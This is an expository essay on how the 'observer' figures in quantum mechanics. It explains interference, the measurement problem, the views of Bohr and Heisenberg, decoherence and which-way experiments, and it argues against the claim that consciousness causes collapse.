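# The observer in quantum mechanics and the appeal to quantum physics in theories of consciousness

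## What does quantum mechanics say, and where does the observer come in?

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. Physicists worked out its mathematics in the mid-1920s, and technologies from computer chips to medical scanners now depend on it. It predicts the results of measurements only as probabilities. Its textbook form has one rule for systems left alone and another for systems that someone or something measures. Early physicists often explained the second rule by speaking of an observer. Popular writers have taken that observer to be a mind, and have argued from this that consciousness shapes reality or is itself a quantum process.

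Readers need about half a dozen ideas from physics to assess those arguments, and nearly all of these ideas appear in a single experiment on particles of light.

### One photon and two paths

Dhand, D'Souza and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding quantum physics through simple experiments*, explain an experiment for students with no background in physics. A source fires photons, the particles of light, one at a time at a beam-splitter, a mirror that lets half of a beam through and reflects the rest. A detector stands at the end of each outgoing path. Each photon sets off exactly one detector. Over many photons, each detector fires half the time, in no discernible order.

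To predict this, a physicist writes down the photon's quantum state, or wave function: the mathematical object from which the theory calculates the probabilities of measurement results. The state gives each possible result a weight, which physicists call an amplitude. Transmission through a beam-splitter multiplies the amplitude by 1/√2, and reflection multiplies it by i/√2. (The i is the square root of −1. It records that reflection shifts a wave by a quarter of a cycle, and its size is 1.) After the beam-splitter the state is therefore

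(1/√2) × [transmitted path] + (i/√2) × [reflected path]

A weighted sum like this one, whose parts belong to different results, is called a superposition. Under the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude, which here is 1/2 for each path.

The results so far are consistent with each photon going one way or the other at random, like a tossed coin, but the result of the next experiment is not. Two mirrors bring the paths back together at a second beam-splitter, with detectors D1 and D2 behind it, and every photon goes to D2. There are four possible routes through the two beam-splitters. Two lead to D1, where both beam-splitters transmit the photon or both reflect it, and two lead to D2, where one transmits it and the other reflects it. If photons went one way or the other at random, they would take each route a quarter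 of the time, so D1 and D2 would each detect half of them.

The amplitudes account for this. They multiply along a route, and they add where two routes end in the same result.

| Route | Ends at | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitted, transmitted | D1 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2 |
| Reflected, reflected | D1 | i/√2 × i/√2 = −1/2 |
| Transmitted, reflected | D2 | 1/√2 × i/√2 = i/2 |
| Reflected, transmitted | D2 | i/√2 × 1/√2 = i/2 |

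At D1 the sum is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the probability is 0. At D2 it is i/2 + i/2 = i, whose squared size is 1, so the probability is 1. This adding and cancelling, called interference, also explains why lengthening one path by half a wavelength sends every photon to D1 instead. In the coin-toss picture, changing one path could affect at most half of the photons.

Now suppose the experimenter places in each path a detector that registers a passing photon without absorbing it. Exactly one of these path detectors fires for each photon, and D1 and D2 each fire half the time again. Changing the length of a path no longer affects how often they fire. A single path detector has the same effect as two, because its failure to fire also shows which path the photon took. Dhand and colleagues follow custom in describing this as what happens when one "observes" the photon's path. Most popular accounts bring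 in the observer at this point.

In the mathematics, the change is that the state now has to cover the photon and the path detectors together:

(1/√2) × [transmitted path, record "transmitted"] + (i/√2) × [reflected path, record "reflected"]

The photon and detectors are now entangled, meaning that their joint state does not separate into one state for the photon and another for the detectors. The two routes to D1, whose amplitudes used to cancel, now leave different records. Because they no longer end in the same result, their probabilities add instead of their amplitudes, and the probability of detection at D1 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Air molecules and stray light can carry away a record of the path much as a detector does, and physicists call the resulting loss of interference decoherence.

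### Two rules that do not fit together

The Schrödinger equation, which the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger devised in 1926, governs a system between measurements. It is deterministic, so the state at one moment fixes the state at every later moment. It is also linear, meaning that each part of a superposition changes as it would alone, and the parts keep their weights.

In the textbook account, physicists stop using the Schrödinger equation when a measurement takes place and apply collapse, which replaces the superposition with the state that matches the result. If the path detectors record "transmitted", the photon's state becomes [transmitted path] and the other part drops out. The result is random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Collapse makes sense because a second measurement straight after the first gives the same result, so the new state must assign that result a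 probability of 1.

Schrödinger pointed out how badly the two rules match in a 1935 paper, which Trimmer (1980) translated as *The Present Situation in Quantum Mechanics*. He compared the quantum state to a catalogue of expectations and wrote that its sudden change on measurement has "nothing whatever in common with its orderly development between two measurements."

How strange collapse is depends on what the quantum state represents. *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two readings. If the state represents only what someone knows, collapse is a revision of that knowledge, as when a card player rules out possibilities after a card is turned face up. If the state represents physical reality, collapse is an abrupt physical event. Much confusion about quantum mechanics comes from switching between these readings.

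The deeper problem is that detectors are made of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation should apply to them too. A working detector reads "transmitted" when a photon takes the transmitted path and "reflected" when it takes the reflected path. If the photon is in a superposition of both paths, the equation's linearity implies that the photon and detector end up in the entangled state above, which includes both readings. The collapse rule instead gives a single reading, which is what experimenters find. The philosopher David Albert, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Quantum Theory*, calls the two rules "flatly in contradiction with one another." The measurement problem is the question of why measurements give single results when the Schrödinger equation alone predicts superpositions of results.

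Textbook quantum mechanics does not define "measurement" precisely, so it does not tell physicists exactly when to switch rules. This causes little trouble in the laboratory, because physicists can move the dividing line, known as the Heisenberg cut, and treat more of the apparatus with the Schrödinger equation until including more makes a negligible difference to the predictions. The vagueness does matter to anyone who wants the theory to describe how a definite result comes about.

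Schrödinger's cat makes the difficulty vivid. In the same 1935 paper he imagined a cat shut in a steel chamber with a Geiger counter and a speck of radioactive material. The speck is so small that in one hour perhaps one atom decays and, with equal probability, perhaps none does. If an atom decays, the counter trips a relay, a hammer falls, and a flask of hydrocyanic acid breaks and kills the cat. Apply only the Schrödinger equation to the whole chamber, and after an hour the state is, in outline,

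(1/√2) × [no decay, living cat] + (1/√2) × [decay, dead cat]

Anyone who opens the chamber finds the cat either alive or dead. Schrödinger called such cases "quite ridiculous", and he used this one to challenge the idea that the quantum state pictures a reality that is itself blurred. He accepted that blurring inside an atom need not be a problem. But the chamber turns an uncertainty about one atom into an uncertainty about something large enough to see, and "blurred" seems the wrong word for a cat. He compared an out-of-focus photograph with a sharp photograph of fog. The cat suggests that the quantum state is not simply a sharp picture of a blurred reality.

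### What an interpretation adds

Physicists agree on the rules for assigning quantum states and calculating probabilities. An interpretation of quantum mechanics is an account of what, if anything, the success of these rules implies about the world. In some interpretations, the state is not a complete description of a system, or does not describe reality at all. Others change the Schrödinger equation so that collapse happens by itself. In the many-worlds interpretation, the equation is unchanged and every possible result occurs.

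The main interpretations agree on nearly all predictions, including every number in the two-path experiment. Theories that alter the equation are a partial exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they match the standard probabilities very closely in every experiment so far, but depart from them in other experiments that physicists might one day run. For now, the choice between interpretations depends mostly on considerations other than data, and opinion is divided. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported on a survey by the journal *Nature* with 1,101 respondents, most of them physicists. The Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views that descends from Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and their colleagues, came first with 36%. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, while the rest called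 it adequate or merely useful.

### Three things "observer" can mean

Many terms in quantum mechanics suggest that someone is watching. Physicists call any measurable quantity an "observable", and for decades they called the measurement problem the problem of observation. The word "observer" has at least three meanings in quantum mechanics.

The word "observer" can mean a measuring device, or any physical interaction that leaves a record. The detectors in the two-path experiment are observers in this sense. Schrödinger defined measurement similarly in 1935, as an arranged interaction between an object and an instrument whose pointer gives the same reading if one repeats the process immediately.

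"Observer" can also mean a user of the theory, someone who assigns a quantum state to a system and revises it when new information arrives. A physicist who reads the path detectors' record and discards half of the superposition is an observer in this sense. A computer program that makes the same revisions is arguably one too.

Or it can mean a conscious being, one for whom hearing the click of a detector is an experience.

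A physicist at work is usually an observer in all three senses at once. Light from the display strikes her retina, she updates the state in her notebook, and she has the experience of seeing a number. That makes it easy to switch meanings mid-sentence. Physicists disagree about which meaning the theory needs. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, a blog post on the *Nature* survey, 9% of respondents said that measurement requires a conscious observer, 56% said that it requires an observer but that interaction with a large-scale environment can count as one, and 28% said that it requires no observer.

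### Consciousness and the popular argument

Consciousness here means experience, such as what it is like to taste salt or feel a toothache. It differs from being awake and from the ability to react to the world and report on it, although in people these usually go together. Neuroscience has made progress in explaining how brains tell stimuli apart, store memories and control speech. Even a full explanation of those abilities would seem to leave open why any physical process comes with experience. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness in the 1990s, and philosophers still disagree about whether it has a solution or is even a genuine problem.

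Quantum mechanics and consciousness thus each have a famous unsolved problem, and popular writing often joins the two. The physicist Fritjof Capra, for example, wrote in his 1975 bestseller *The Tao of Physics* that the human observer is necessary even to define the properties of an object. Versions of the reasoning differ in detail, but laid out in full the popular argument has five steps:

1. Quantum systems have no definite properties until someone or something observes them. The photon has no definite path, and the cat is neither simply alive nor simply dead.
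2. Observing requires a conscious mind.
3. So consciousness produces the definite results that people find when they look.
4. So consciousness is more than ordinary brain physics, or is itself a quantum process.
5. So minds can shape events, by attention, intention or belief.

Not everyone who accepts one of these steps accepts the rest. A person can hold that consciousness brings about definite results without holding that it influences which results occur, or think that the brain relies on quantum processes while rejecting steps 2 and 3.

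## What did Bohr and Heisenberg mean by an observer?

Popular accounts often credit the first two steps of that argument to the physicists who first interpreted quantum mechanics, but the two most important, Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, did not think that a mind brings about the result of a measurement. Bohr was a Danish physicist who led research on the atom in Copenhagen. Heisenberg, a German physicist who worked closely with him, set out the basic principles of the theory in 1925. Both men wrote often about observation. Bohr used "observer" to mean, roughly, an experimenter with an instrument. Heisenberg meant the same, but his observer also had to keep the quantum state up to date.

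### Bohr: instruments and reports

Bohr's starting point was that physicists must be able to tell other people what they did in an experiment and what they found (*Discussions with Einstein on Epistemological Problems in Atomic Physics*, 1949). To do that, they have to say where the photographic plate stood, when the counter fired and how far the pointer moved. They need the ordinary concepts of position, time, momentum and energy, which classical physics had already made exact.

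This demand concerned vocabulary. Bohr did not think instruments obey different laws from atoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Copenhagen Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he sometimes included parts of the measuring instrument in the system he treated quantum mechanically.

Bohr next argued that the classical concepts do not all apply at once. To measure something, an experimenter lets it interact with an instrument. In classical physics she can calculate the effect of that interaction and subtract it, but in quantum mechanics she cannot, because the uncertainty in a body's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is never less than roughly h, Planck's constant. Heisenberg found this relation in 1927.

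In one of Bohr's examples, a particle passes through a single slit in one screen, then through a second screen with two slits, and hits a photographic plate. If the experimenter bolts the first screen to the bench, an interference pattern of light and dark bands builds up on the plate as more particles arrive. If she leaves the first screen free to move, she can use its recoil to work out which of the two slits each particle headed for, but then no bands form.

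A particle of wavelength λ has momentum h/λ. If the directions from the first slit to the two later slits differ by a small angle θ, the two possible recoils differ by about hθ/λ. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know the first screen's momentum more precisely than that. Heisenberg's relation then makes the screen's position uncertain by at least about λ/θ. If the double slit stands halfway between the first screen and the plate, λ/θ is also the distance from one bright band to the next. Because the first screen's position varies from particle to particle, the bands fall in different places and the pattern blurs into an even grey.

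The two arrangements exclude each other, and Bohr called the information they give complementary. He concluded that it makes sense to ascribe a position or a momentum to a particle only in relation to an arrangement suited to measuring that quantity. In his early papers he wrote as if the instrument disturbed the particle. He dropped this language after 1935, when Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. "Disturbance" suggests that the particle already had definite values for the instrument to change, and Bohr denied that it did.

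The experimenter decides whether to bolt the screen down, and her decision determines which properties she can talk about. But once the conditions are in place, Bohr wrote, it is "certainly not possible for the observer to influence the events" that follow. When Bohr occasionally called quantum phenomena subjective, he applied the word to relativity as well. Lengths and times in relativity depend on a frame of reference, which is defined by rods and clocks and doesn't involve anyone's state of mind.

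In his essay *Atoms and Human Knowledge*, Bohr gave two examples of how a measurement ends. An electron leaves a spot on a photographic plate, or a particle sets off an electric discharge in a counter. In both, a single particle triggers an irreversible change large enough for people to see. The plate and the counter are also heavy enough for physicists to ignore Planck's constant when they describe them. People read a counter in the same way as they read a kitchen scale, and Bohr concluded that "there is, strictly speaking, no new observational problem in atomic physics."

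### Why Bohr had no use for collapse

According to the Stanford entry, Bohr never spoke of collapse because he did not see the quantum state as a picture of anything physical. He called the mathematics a "purely symbolic scheme" for predicting results.

He had two arguments for this. The first, that the equations contain the square root of −1, looks weak, since the use of imaginary numbers may be largely a matter of convention. The second is better. The wave function of one electron is spread over ordinary three-dimensional space, but the wave function of two electrons needs six dimensions and that of a hundred needs three hundred, so a wave function of several electrons is not a wave in ordinary space. If physicists use the wave function only to calculate odds, nothing physical has to change abruptly when they get a result.

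This differs from the card player's change of knowledge because the card's face was fixed all along, while Bohr denied that the electron had a definite position before anyone set up an experiment to measure it.

Schrödinger's cat did not trouble Bohr either. He thought a measurement ends with an irreversible record, and the discharge of the Geiger counter in the chamber is such a record. The counter either discharges or does not, so for Bohr the cat is dead or alive long before anyone opens the chamber. Step 1 of the popular argument therefore combines a claim about the photon's path, which he would have accepted in some form, with a claim about the cat, which he rejected.

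Some of Bohr's writing encouraged looser readings. He liked to quote an old saying that people are both actors and spectators in the drama of existence. He also looked for complementarity far outside physics, between justice and charity and between mechanical and purposeful accounts of living things, and he thought that psychology involved complementary descriptions in as strict a sense as atomic physics. But he was comparing the conditions under which people describe things, not proposing that quantum events produce life or thought. He wrote that quantum phenomena show "no feature suggesting the notion of life", and that the language of mental experience is even further from the language of physics than the language of biology is.

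### Heisenberg: a fact and a state of knowledge

Heisenberg connected the observer more closely to the mathematics than Bohr did. In *Physics and Philosophy* (1958), he divided the use of quantum mechanics into three steps. The physicist translates the initial experimental situation into a "probability function", Heisenberg's name for the quantum state, calculates how it changes with time, and uses it to predict the result of a new measurement. He held that nobody can describe what happens to the system between the two measurements, and that trying to do so leads to contradictions such as those in the coin-toss picture of the photon.

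Heisenberg thought that the state represents "partly a fact and partly our knowledge of a fact." Suppose that a physicist measures an electron's position with an imprecise instrument. The state she writes down gives the electron a range of possible positions and velocities. Some of that spread comes from the uncertainty relation, and no instrument could remove it. The rest comes from her equipment, and a colleague with a better instrument would write down a narrower state for the same electron. Heisenberg regarded the first part as objective. It expresses tendencies in the electron itself, which he called *potentia*, a word he borrowed from Aristotle. The second part is subjective in the sense that it can differ from one person to another. In ideal cases it is negligible.

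A measurement then involves two changes, which can happen at different times. Suppose a counter fires at noon and the physicist reads its display at five past. According to Heisenberg, something possible becomes actual at noon, as soon as the object interacts with the measuring device and, through it, with the rest of the world. This change is "not connected with the act of registration" in anyone's mind. At five past, the physicist learns the result and replaces her old probability function with a new one. This second change is the collapse, which Heisenberg called the quantum jump, and it is sudden because knowledge can change suddenly.

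So in one sense Heisenberg's collapse does take place when a mind registers a result, because the physicist's description changes at that moment. But the counter fired five minutes earlier, and it would have fired even if she had gone home.

Heisenberg explicitly warned that quantum theory "does not contain genuine subjective features" and does not make the physicist's mind a part of the atomic event. Later in the same book, he wrote that physics can still proceed "without mentioning ourselves as individuals", although human beings made it. Readers can easily miss this because some of his other remarks, taken out of context, could pass for the view that minds make reality. He wrote that the word "happens" applies only to observations, that a measuring device deserves the name only if it interacts with the observer, and that physicists study "nature exposed to our method of questioning". In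 context, the last remark is about instruments that people build and concepts that they inherit.

Heisenberg's account leaves unclear when the state changes. If part of the state is objective, and the possible becomes actual at noon, then the objective part should presumably change at noon. Yet he put the whole discontinuous change at the moment when somebody registers the result. Scholars have read him in different ways on this point. The Stanford entry cites a 2010 classification by J. R. Henderson in which Heisenberg treats collapse as an objective physical process that nobody can analyse further. That reading is hard to reconcile with the passage about registration.

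### Moving the cut

Heisenberg began every analysis by dividing the world into the object, which has a quantum state, and everything else, which physicists describe in classical terms. This division is known as the Heisenberg cut, and he called it partly arbitrary because moving it outwards does not change the predictions.

Suppose an atom has an even chance of decaying within an hour. A counter beside it switches on a lamp if the atom decays, a camera photographs the lamp at the end of the hour, and a physicist looks at the photograph. The cut can go in at least three places.

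| Where the cut falls | Quantum state after an hour, in outline | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Between atom and counter | (1/√2) × [intact] + (1/√2) × [decayed] | The counter switches on the lamp with probability 1/2 |
| Between counter and photograph | (1/√2) × [intact, lamp off] + (1/√2) × [decayed, lamp on] | The photograph shows a lit lamp with probability 1/2 |
| Between photograph and eye | (1/√2) × [intact, lamp off, dark photograph] + (1/√2) × [decayed, lamp on, bright photograph] | The physicist sees a lit lamp with probability 1/2 |

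The number is the same in each row because the Schrödinger equation is linear. Each new link in the chain copies the record into another object without changing the weights. The mathematics also allows a physicist to add the retina and the optic nerve. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann extended the chain up to the observer's mind, and the view that consciousness causes collapse later developed from this step.

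There is less freedom to move the cut in the other direction. If we place it just after the first beam-splitter in the two-path experiment, we treat the photon from there on as an ordinary object on one path or the other. We would then predict that detector D1 fires half the time, but it never fires. The cut has to come after the point at which the parts of the superposition can no longer interfere in any way that matters to the experiment. Where that point lies is a question of physics, which the theory of decoherence addresses.

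Bohr agreed that the line could move. He called its position "purely a matter of practical convenience", but said that in each experiment some things, such as the scales and clocks that define positions and times, must stay on the classical side. But he disliked calling the division arbitrary. Heisenberg reports his objection that a physicist sets out to understand a particular phenomenon, so the matter or radiation that takes part in it is the natural object, and the tools for studying it belong on the other side.

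The physicist's eye is one of several possible places for the cut, and putting it there doesn't improve any prediction. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that the quantum description stops at the mind, though the movable cut is sometimes taken as evidence for it.

### Was there ever one Copenhagen interpretation?

Bohr and Heisenberg disagreed about whether collapse is part of the theory. They also meant different things by complementarity. Bohr held that a description of a particle in space and time was complementary to one that applies the conservation of energy and momentum. Heisenberg instead held that it was complementary to the smooth change of the quantum state under the Schrödinger equation. In his version, a measurement interrupts that change, so collapse is central to the theory.

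The historian and philosopher Don Howard argued in 2004 that the unified Copenhagen interpretation was "an invention of the mid-1950s, for which Heisenberg is chiefly responsible". He holds that it replaced Bohr's view with Heisenberg's own, in which the observer has a privileged role and observation makes the state collapse. The name seems to have first appeared in an essay Heisenberg published in 1955. Information Philosopher, a self-published website, links the new name to a rival theory of 1952, in which the physicist David Bohm restored definite particle paths. Howard adds that Bohm and the philosophers Karl Popper, Paul Feyerabend and Norwood Russell Hanson then helped spread the name by criticizing Heisenberg's version.

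There is strong evidence that Bohr and Heisenberg differed. Bohr once distanced himself from what he saw as Heisenberg's more subjective reading, and later work by the historian Kristian Camilleri supports the contrast. Howard's description of Heisenberg as "distinctively subjectivist" needs more care, because it fits what Heisenberg stressed better than what he asserted. In *Physics and Philosophy*, Heisenberg denies that the mind plays a part in the atomic event.

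Scholars also disagree about Bohr. Popper and the philosopher Mario Bunge accused him of subjectivism in the 1960s, and in 1999 the historian Mara Beller argued that his statements make sense only if he was a radical operationalist or a simple-minded positivist, who took talk about atoms to be talk about laboratory procedures or observations. Philosophers have since come close to agreeing that he was neither a subjectivist nor a positivist, but they still disagree about what he was. Jan Faye and Henry Folse both think that Bohr believed in atoms but did not take quantum theory for a literal picture of them. Faye calls this position antirealism, while Folse calls it realism. Dennis Dieks argues that Bohr thought the quantum state carries information about the world even though it is not a physical wave. A minority also doubt the standard claim that he rejected collapse. These disputes are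 about how much the theory describes, and they do not support the idea that Bohr thought consciousness acts on atoms.

### Bell's complaint and a reply

The best-known attack on this way of thinking came from John Bell, a physicist at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. In his 1990 article *Against 'Measurement'*, he criticised the textbook rules for leaving "measurement" undefined. He asked mockingly whether the wave function of the world had to wait billions of years to collapse, until a single-celled creature appeared, or a little longer, until there was someone with a PhD. He accepted that the theory works for all practical purposes, but argued that a fundamental theory should not depend on a boundary that its users place by good judgement.

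The complaint applies more strongly to Heisenberg than to Bohr. Heisenberg said that something in the world changes from possible to actual when an object interacts with a measuring device. If so, it is fair to ask which interactions cause this change. His answer, that the device must be in contact with the rest of the world, is a sensible start but does not specify exactly which interactions qualify. Bohr did not claim that any such change happens at the cut, so he had less to explain about where the cut falls.

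Camilleri gives probably the clearest defence of Bohr. A physicist can give a piece of apparatus a quantum state when she regards it as a physical structure, but she has to describe it in classical terms when she regards it as a source of information about another object. On this reading, "measuring instrument" is a word like "ruler". Almost any stiff object can serve as a ruler, and nobody looks to physics to find out which objects are rulers in themselves. Henrik Zinkernagel makes the related point that physicists can treat any object as a quantum system, but not all objects at once, because they need something to measure against.

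Mauro Dorato sees a difficulty here, which the Stanford entry also reports. Bohr believed that atoms are real and described the making of a record as an irreversible physical process. This raises the question of how that process occurs in apparatus made of atoms, and saying what an instrument does in an experiment doesn't answer it. Dieks replies that a superposition has no empirical meaning apart from experiments described in classical terms, so physicists need not explain how it turns into a single result.

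That reply should satisfy someone who wants reliable predictions about records, but Bohr gives no account of how one particular record comes about, and Bell thought physicists should want one. However, the lack of a definition of "measurement" is not a reason to bring in consciousness, an idea Bell was partly mocking in his joke about the PhD.

### What physicists mean by "Copenhagen" now

Copenhagen, the most popular interpretation in *Nature*'s 2025 survey with 36%, is therefore not a single doctrine. Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* (2025) reports that the journal contacted 15,582 physicists and 1,101 replied, or 7%. Physicists with an interest in interpretation may well have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are a rough guide to opinion in the field. More than half of those who chose Copenhagen said they were not very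 confident in their choice.

The survey included a footnote acknowledging that Copenhagen is a popular label and "not a self-consistent interpretation." In *There is no Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics*, the historian Noemi Bolzenetti asks what view the 399 people who picked Copenhagen were endorsing.

Survey respondents who chose the Copenhagen interpretation seem to have meant different things by it. Of these, 63% took the wave function to concern knowledge or information, while 29% took it to be something real, a reading Bohr rejected. Among all respondents, according to SelfAwarePatterns, 47% called the wave function just a mathematical tool, 36% thought it represents reality at least in part, and 8% said it represents only subjective beliefs about experimental results. Respondents also split evenly, 45% to 45%, on whether there is a boundary between quantum and classical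 objects, and only 5% thought the boundary is sharp. The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin told Gizmodo that the survey's categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers, so the questions may have caused some of the confusion.

According to the blog's figures, about 100 respondents (9%) said a conscious observer was necessary. Even if all of them had also chosen the Copenhagen interpretation, about 300 of its 399 supporters would not have said so.

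## Does a measurement need anyone to look?

In the two-path experiment, interference disappears when the photon's path leaves a mark on some other object, such as a path detector, whether or not anyone ever examines the mark. This explanation is simpler than the one in many popular accounts, which conclude that a photon behaves differently when someone watches it. Step 2 of the popular argument, that observing requires a conscious mind, gets much of its appeal from the effect of these detectors.

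### How a record removes interference

The path detectors in the two-path experiment recorded the path perfectly. An imperfect record removes only part of the interference, and a slightly more general calculation shows how much.

Call the paths left and right. In physicists' notation, |L⟩ is the state of a particle on the left path and |R⟩ is the state of a particle on the right path. The left path leaves the detector in the state |d_L⟩, and the right path leaves it in |d_R⟩. After the particle and the detector have interacted, their joint state is

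(|L⟩|d_L⟩ + |R⟩|d_R⟩)/√2

The detector can be anything that the particle's path affects, even a single molecule of air. How much it records about the path depends on how similar its two states are. Physicists express this similarity as a number called the overlap, ⟨d_L|d_R⟩. If the two states are identical, the overlap is 1 and the detector has recorded nothing. If some measurement could tell them apart every time, the overlap is 0.

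Now let the paths meet at a screen. At a given spot, the wave from the right path is out of step with the wave from the left by an angle φ, where a full cycle is 2π. Apart from a constant, the two routes to that spot contribute

|d_L⟩ + e^(iφ)|d_R⟩

The probability of finding the particle there is proportional to the squared length of this sum, which has four terms. Each detector state multiplied by itself gives 1, so two of the terms add up to 2. The other two are e^(iφ)⟨d_L|d_R⟩ and e^(−iφ)⟨d_R|d_L⟩. If the overlap is a positive real number V, they add up to 2V cos φ. Dividing everything by 2 gives the pattern

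1 + V cos φ

The angle φ changes across the screen, so the pattern is a row of bright and dark bands, or fringes. V is their visibility, the difference between the brightest and darkest intensities divided by their sum. (If the overlap is a complex number, V is its size, |⟨d_L|d_R⟩|, and the whole pattern also shifts sideways.) When V is 1 the dark bands are completely dark, and when V is 0 there are no bands. The calculation uses only the physical states of the particle and the detector, so the result is the same whether a physicist reads the detector immediately, a year later or never.

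A second number, D, measures how much path information the detector holds. Suppose someone makes the best possible measurement on the detector and then guesses the path. The guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2, so D = 0 means a coin toss and D = 1 means certainty. Berthold-Georg Englert proved in *Fringe Visibility and Which-Way Information* (1996) that a detector's path information limits the visibility:

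D² + V² ≤ 1

For the joint state above, the two sides are equal. An overlap of 0.6, for example, gives V = 0.6 and D = 0.8, so the best guess is right 90% of the time. D depends on what a measurement could reveal, and the fringes fade even if nobody makes that measurement.

Experiments agree with the trade-off. The review *Delayed-choice gedanken experiments and their realizations* (2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which Jacques and colleagues sent single photons through an interferometer and varied how much light its second beam-splitter reflected. They measured V from the fringes and D by blocking one path at a time. As one rose, the other fell, and together they stayed within the limit.

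### From one molecule to a paperclip

Suppose that a particle is in a superposition of two positions and a gas molecule bounces off it. The molecule's final state is slightly different for each position. The two states have an overlap of 0.99, so the molecule carries little information about where the particle is. The distinguishability D is about 0.14, which means that the best guess about the particle's position is right 57% of the time. The visibility of the interference falls by only 1%.

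But if a thousand molecules bounce off the particle independently, their overlaps multiply, and the visibility falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Someone who could gather all thousand molecules and measure them in the best way would be almost certain of the particle's position. Nobody could do this in practice, but the interference still disappears.

This is how decoherence works outside the laboratory. Its speed depends strongly on the distance between the two positions, Δx. When Δx is small, doubling it makes each molecule or photon about four times as effective at recording the position. In the 1980s the physicist Wojciech Zurek derived a widely used estimate for an object in warm surroundings:

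decoherence time ≈ relaxation time × (λ/Δx)²

The relaxation time is roughly how long friction with the surroundings takes to slow the object down. The length λ equals ħ/√(2mkT), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, m is the object's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

A one-gram paperclip at room temperature has a λ of about 4 × 10⁻²³ metres. If it is in a superposition of two positions a thousandth of a millimetre apart, (λ/Δx)² is about 10⁻³³. Even if friction took the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, to slow the paperclip down, the superposition would lose its interference in less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. In a real room friction acts much faster, so decoherence does too.

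The formula fails once Δx exceeds the wavelength of whatever strikes the object. A single photon or molecule is then enough to distinguish the positions, and the decoherence time levels off at about the interval between collisions. For small, cold or well-isolated systems, the decoherence time can be long enough for quantum effects to matter, which is why decoherence times are central to the dispute about such effects in the brain.

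### Experiments in which nobody reads the record

In 1998 Dürr, Nonn and Rempe recorded each atom's path in the atom itself. According to the 2014 review, they split a beam of atoms with a standing wave of laser light, which reflected part of each atom's wave and let the rest through. A second standing wave split both parts again so that they overlapped. When no path was recorded, the interference fringes had a visibility of 75% with the paths 1.3 micrometres apart and 44% with the paths 3.1 micrometres apart.

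They then used two of the atom's internal energy states as the detector. A microwave pulse put each atom into an equal superposition of the two states. The laser light reversed the sign of one part of that superposition, but only on the reflected path. Because of this difference in sign, a second microwave pulse left atoms on the reflected path in one state and atoms on the transmitted path in the other. The fringes vanished, and the three physicists concluded that path information that "could be read out already destroys the interference pattern."

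An experiment with hot molecules makes it hard to maintain that the fringes vanish because people will eventually look at the results. Hackermüller, Hornberger and colleagues (2004), in *Decoherence of matter waves by thermal emission of radiation*, sent molecules of 70 carbon atoms through three gold gratings with slits about half a micrometre wide. Before the molecules reached the gratings, they crossed a laser beam up to 16 times. Each photon they absorbed heated them by about 140 degrees. A hot molecule glows, much like the filament of a light bulb, and the light it gives off can carry away information about its path.

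With the laser off, the fringe visibility was 47%. It fell to 29% at a laser power of 3 watts, 7% at 6 watts and zero at 10.5 watts. The results closely matched a calculation of how much path information the emitted light carried. One or two photons of visible light per molecule were enough to halve the visibility, because their wavelength was short compared with the distance between paths, which was up to about a micrometre. Nobody collected the photons, and the researchers counted the molecules in the same way in every run, so a theory in which human attention removes the fringes gives no reason to expect a difference between the hot and cold runs.

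Experimenters can run into this effect by accident. *Experimental decoherence in molecule interferometry* (2021) notes that the first successful molecule interferometer and the first observation of thermal decoherence differed by only a factor of two in temperature, which nobody had foreseen.

Physicists have now also built a version of Bohr's movable screen, whose recoil reveals a particle's path. An ordinary screen is far too heavy to reveal a photon's path this way. *Tunable Einstein-Bohr recoiling-slit gedankenexperiment at the quantum limit* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that even a one-gram mirror in its lowest state of vibration has a momentum uncertainty about 10¹¹ times a photon's momentum, so the photon's kick would be undetectable.

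Their experiment, which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2025, used a single rubidium atom instead. They trapped the atom in a focused laser beam and cooled it until it was almost motionless. A photon scattered from it in one of two opposite directions, and the atom recoiled the other way. The visibility depends on how much the atom's two recoil states overlap. A tighter trap confines the atom's position, which makes its momentum less certain and its recoil harder to detect. The team's formula for the visibility is V = e^(−2η²), where η is the photon's momentum divided by twice the atom's momentum uncertainty. As they tightened the trap, that uncertainty rose from 0.78 to 1.60 times the photon's momentum, and the predicted visibility rose from about 0.44 to 0.82. The measured values followed the predictions but were slightly lower because the atom had warmed up a little.

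In *Squeezed-slit Bohr-Einstein Interferometer* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the same group abruptly changed the strength of the trap, which briefly squeezed the atom into a narrower range of positions than it has at rest in the tightest trap they used. After they corrected for heat, the visibility reached 0.938, compared with a limit of 0.819 for the atom at rest.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used atoms as the slits in a double-slit experiment. According to MIT News' *Famous double-slit experiment holds up when stripped to its quantum essentials*, the physicists held more than 10,000 atoms in a grid of laser light and shone a beam so weak that each atom scattered at most one photon. When an atom was held more loosely, it carried more information about the photon's path, and the light interfered less. The team got the same result when they switched off the trap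 and measured within about a millionth of a second, before the atoms had moved far. In *Coherent and incoherent light scattering by single-atom wavepackets*, Fedoseev, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain the result by the entanglement between atom and photon, which doesn't require a trap.

### How large can an interfering object be?

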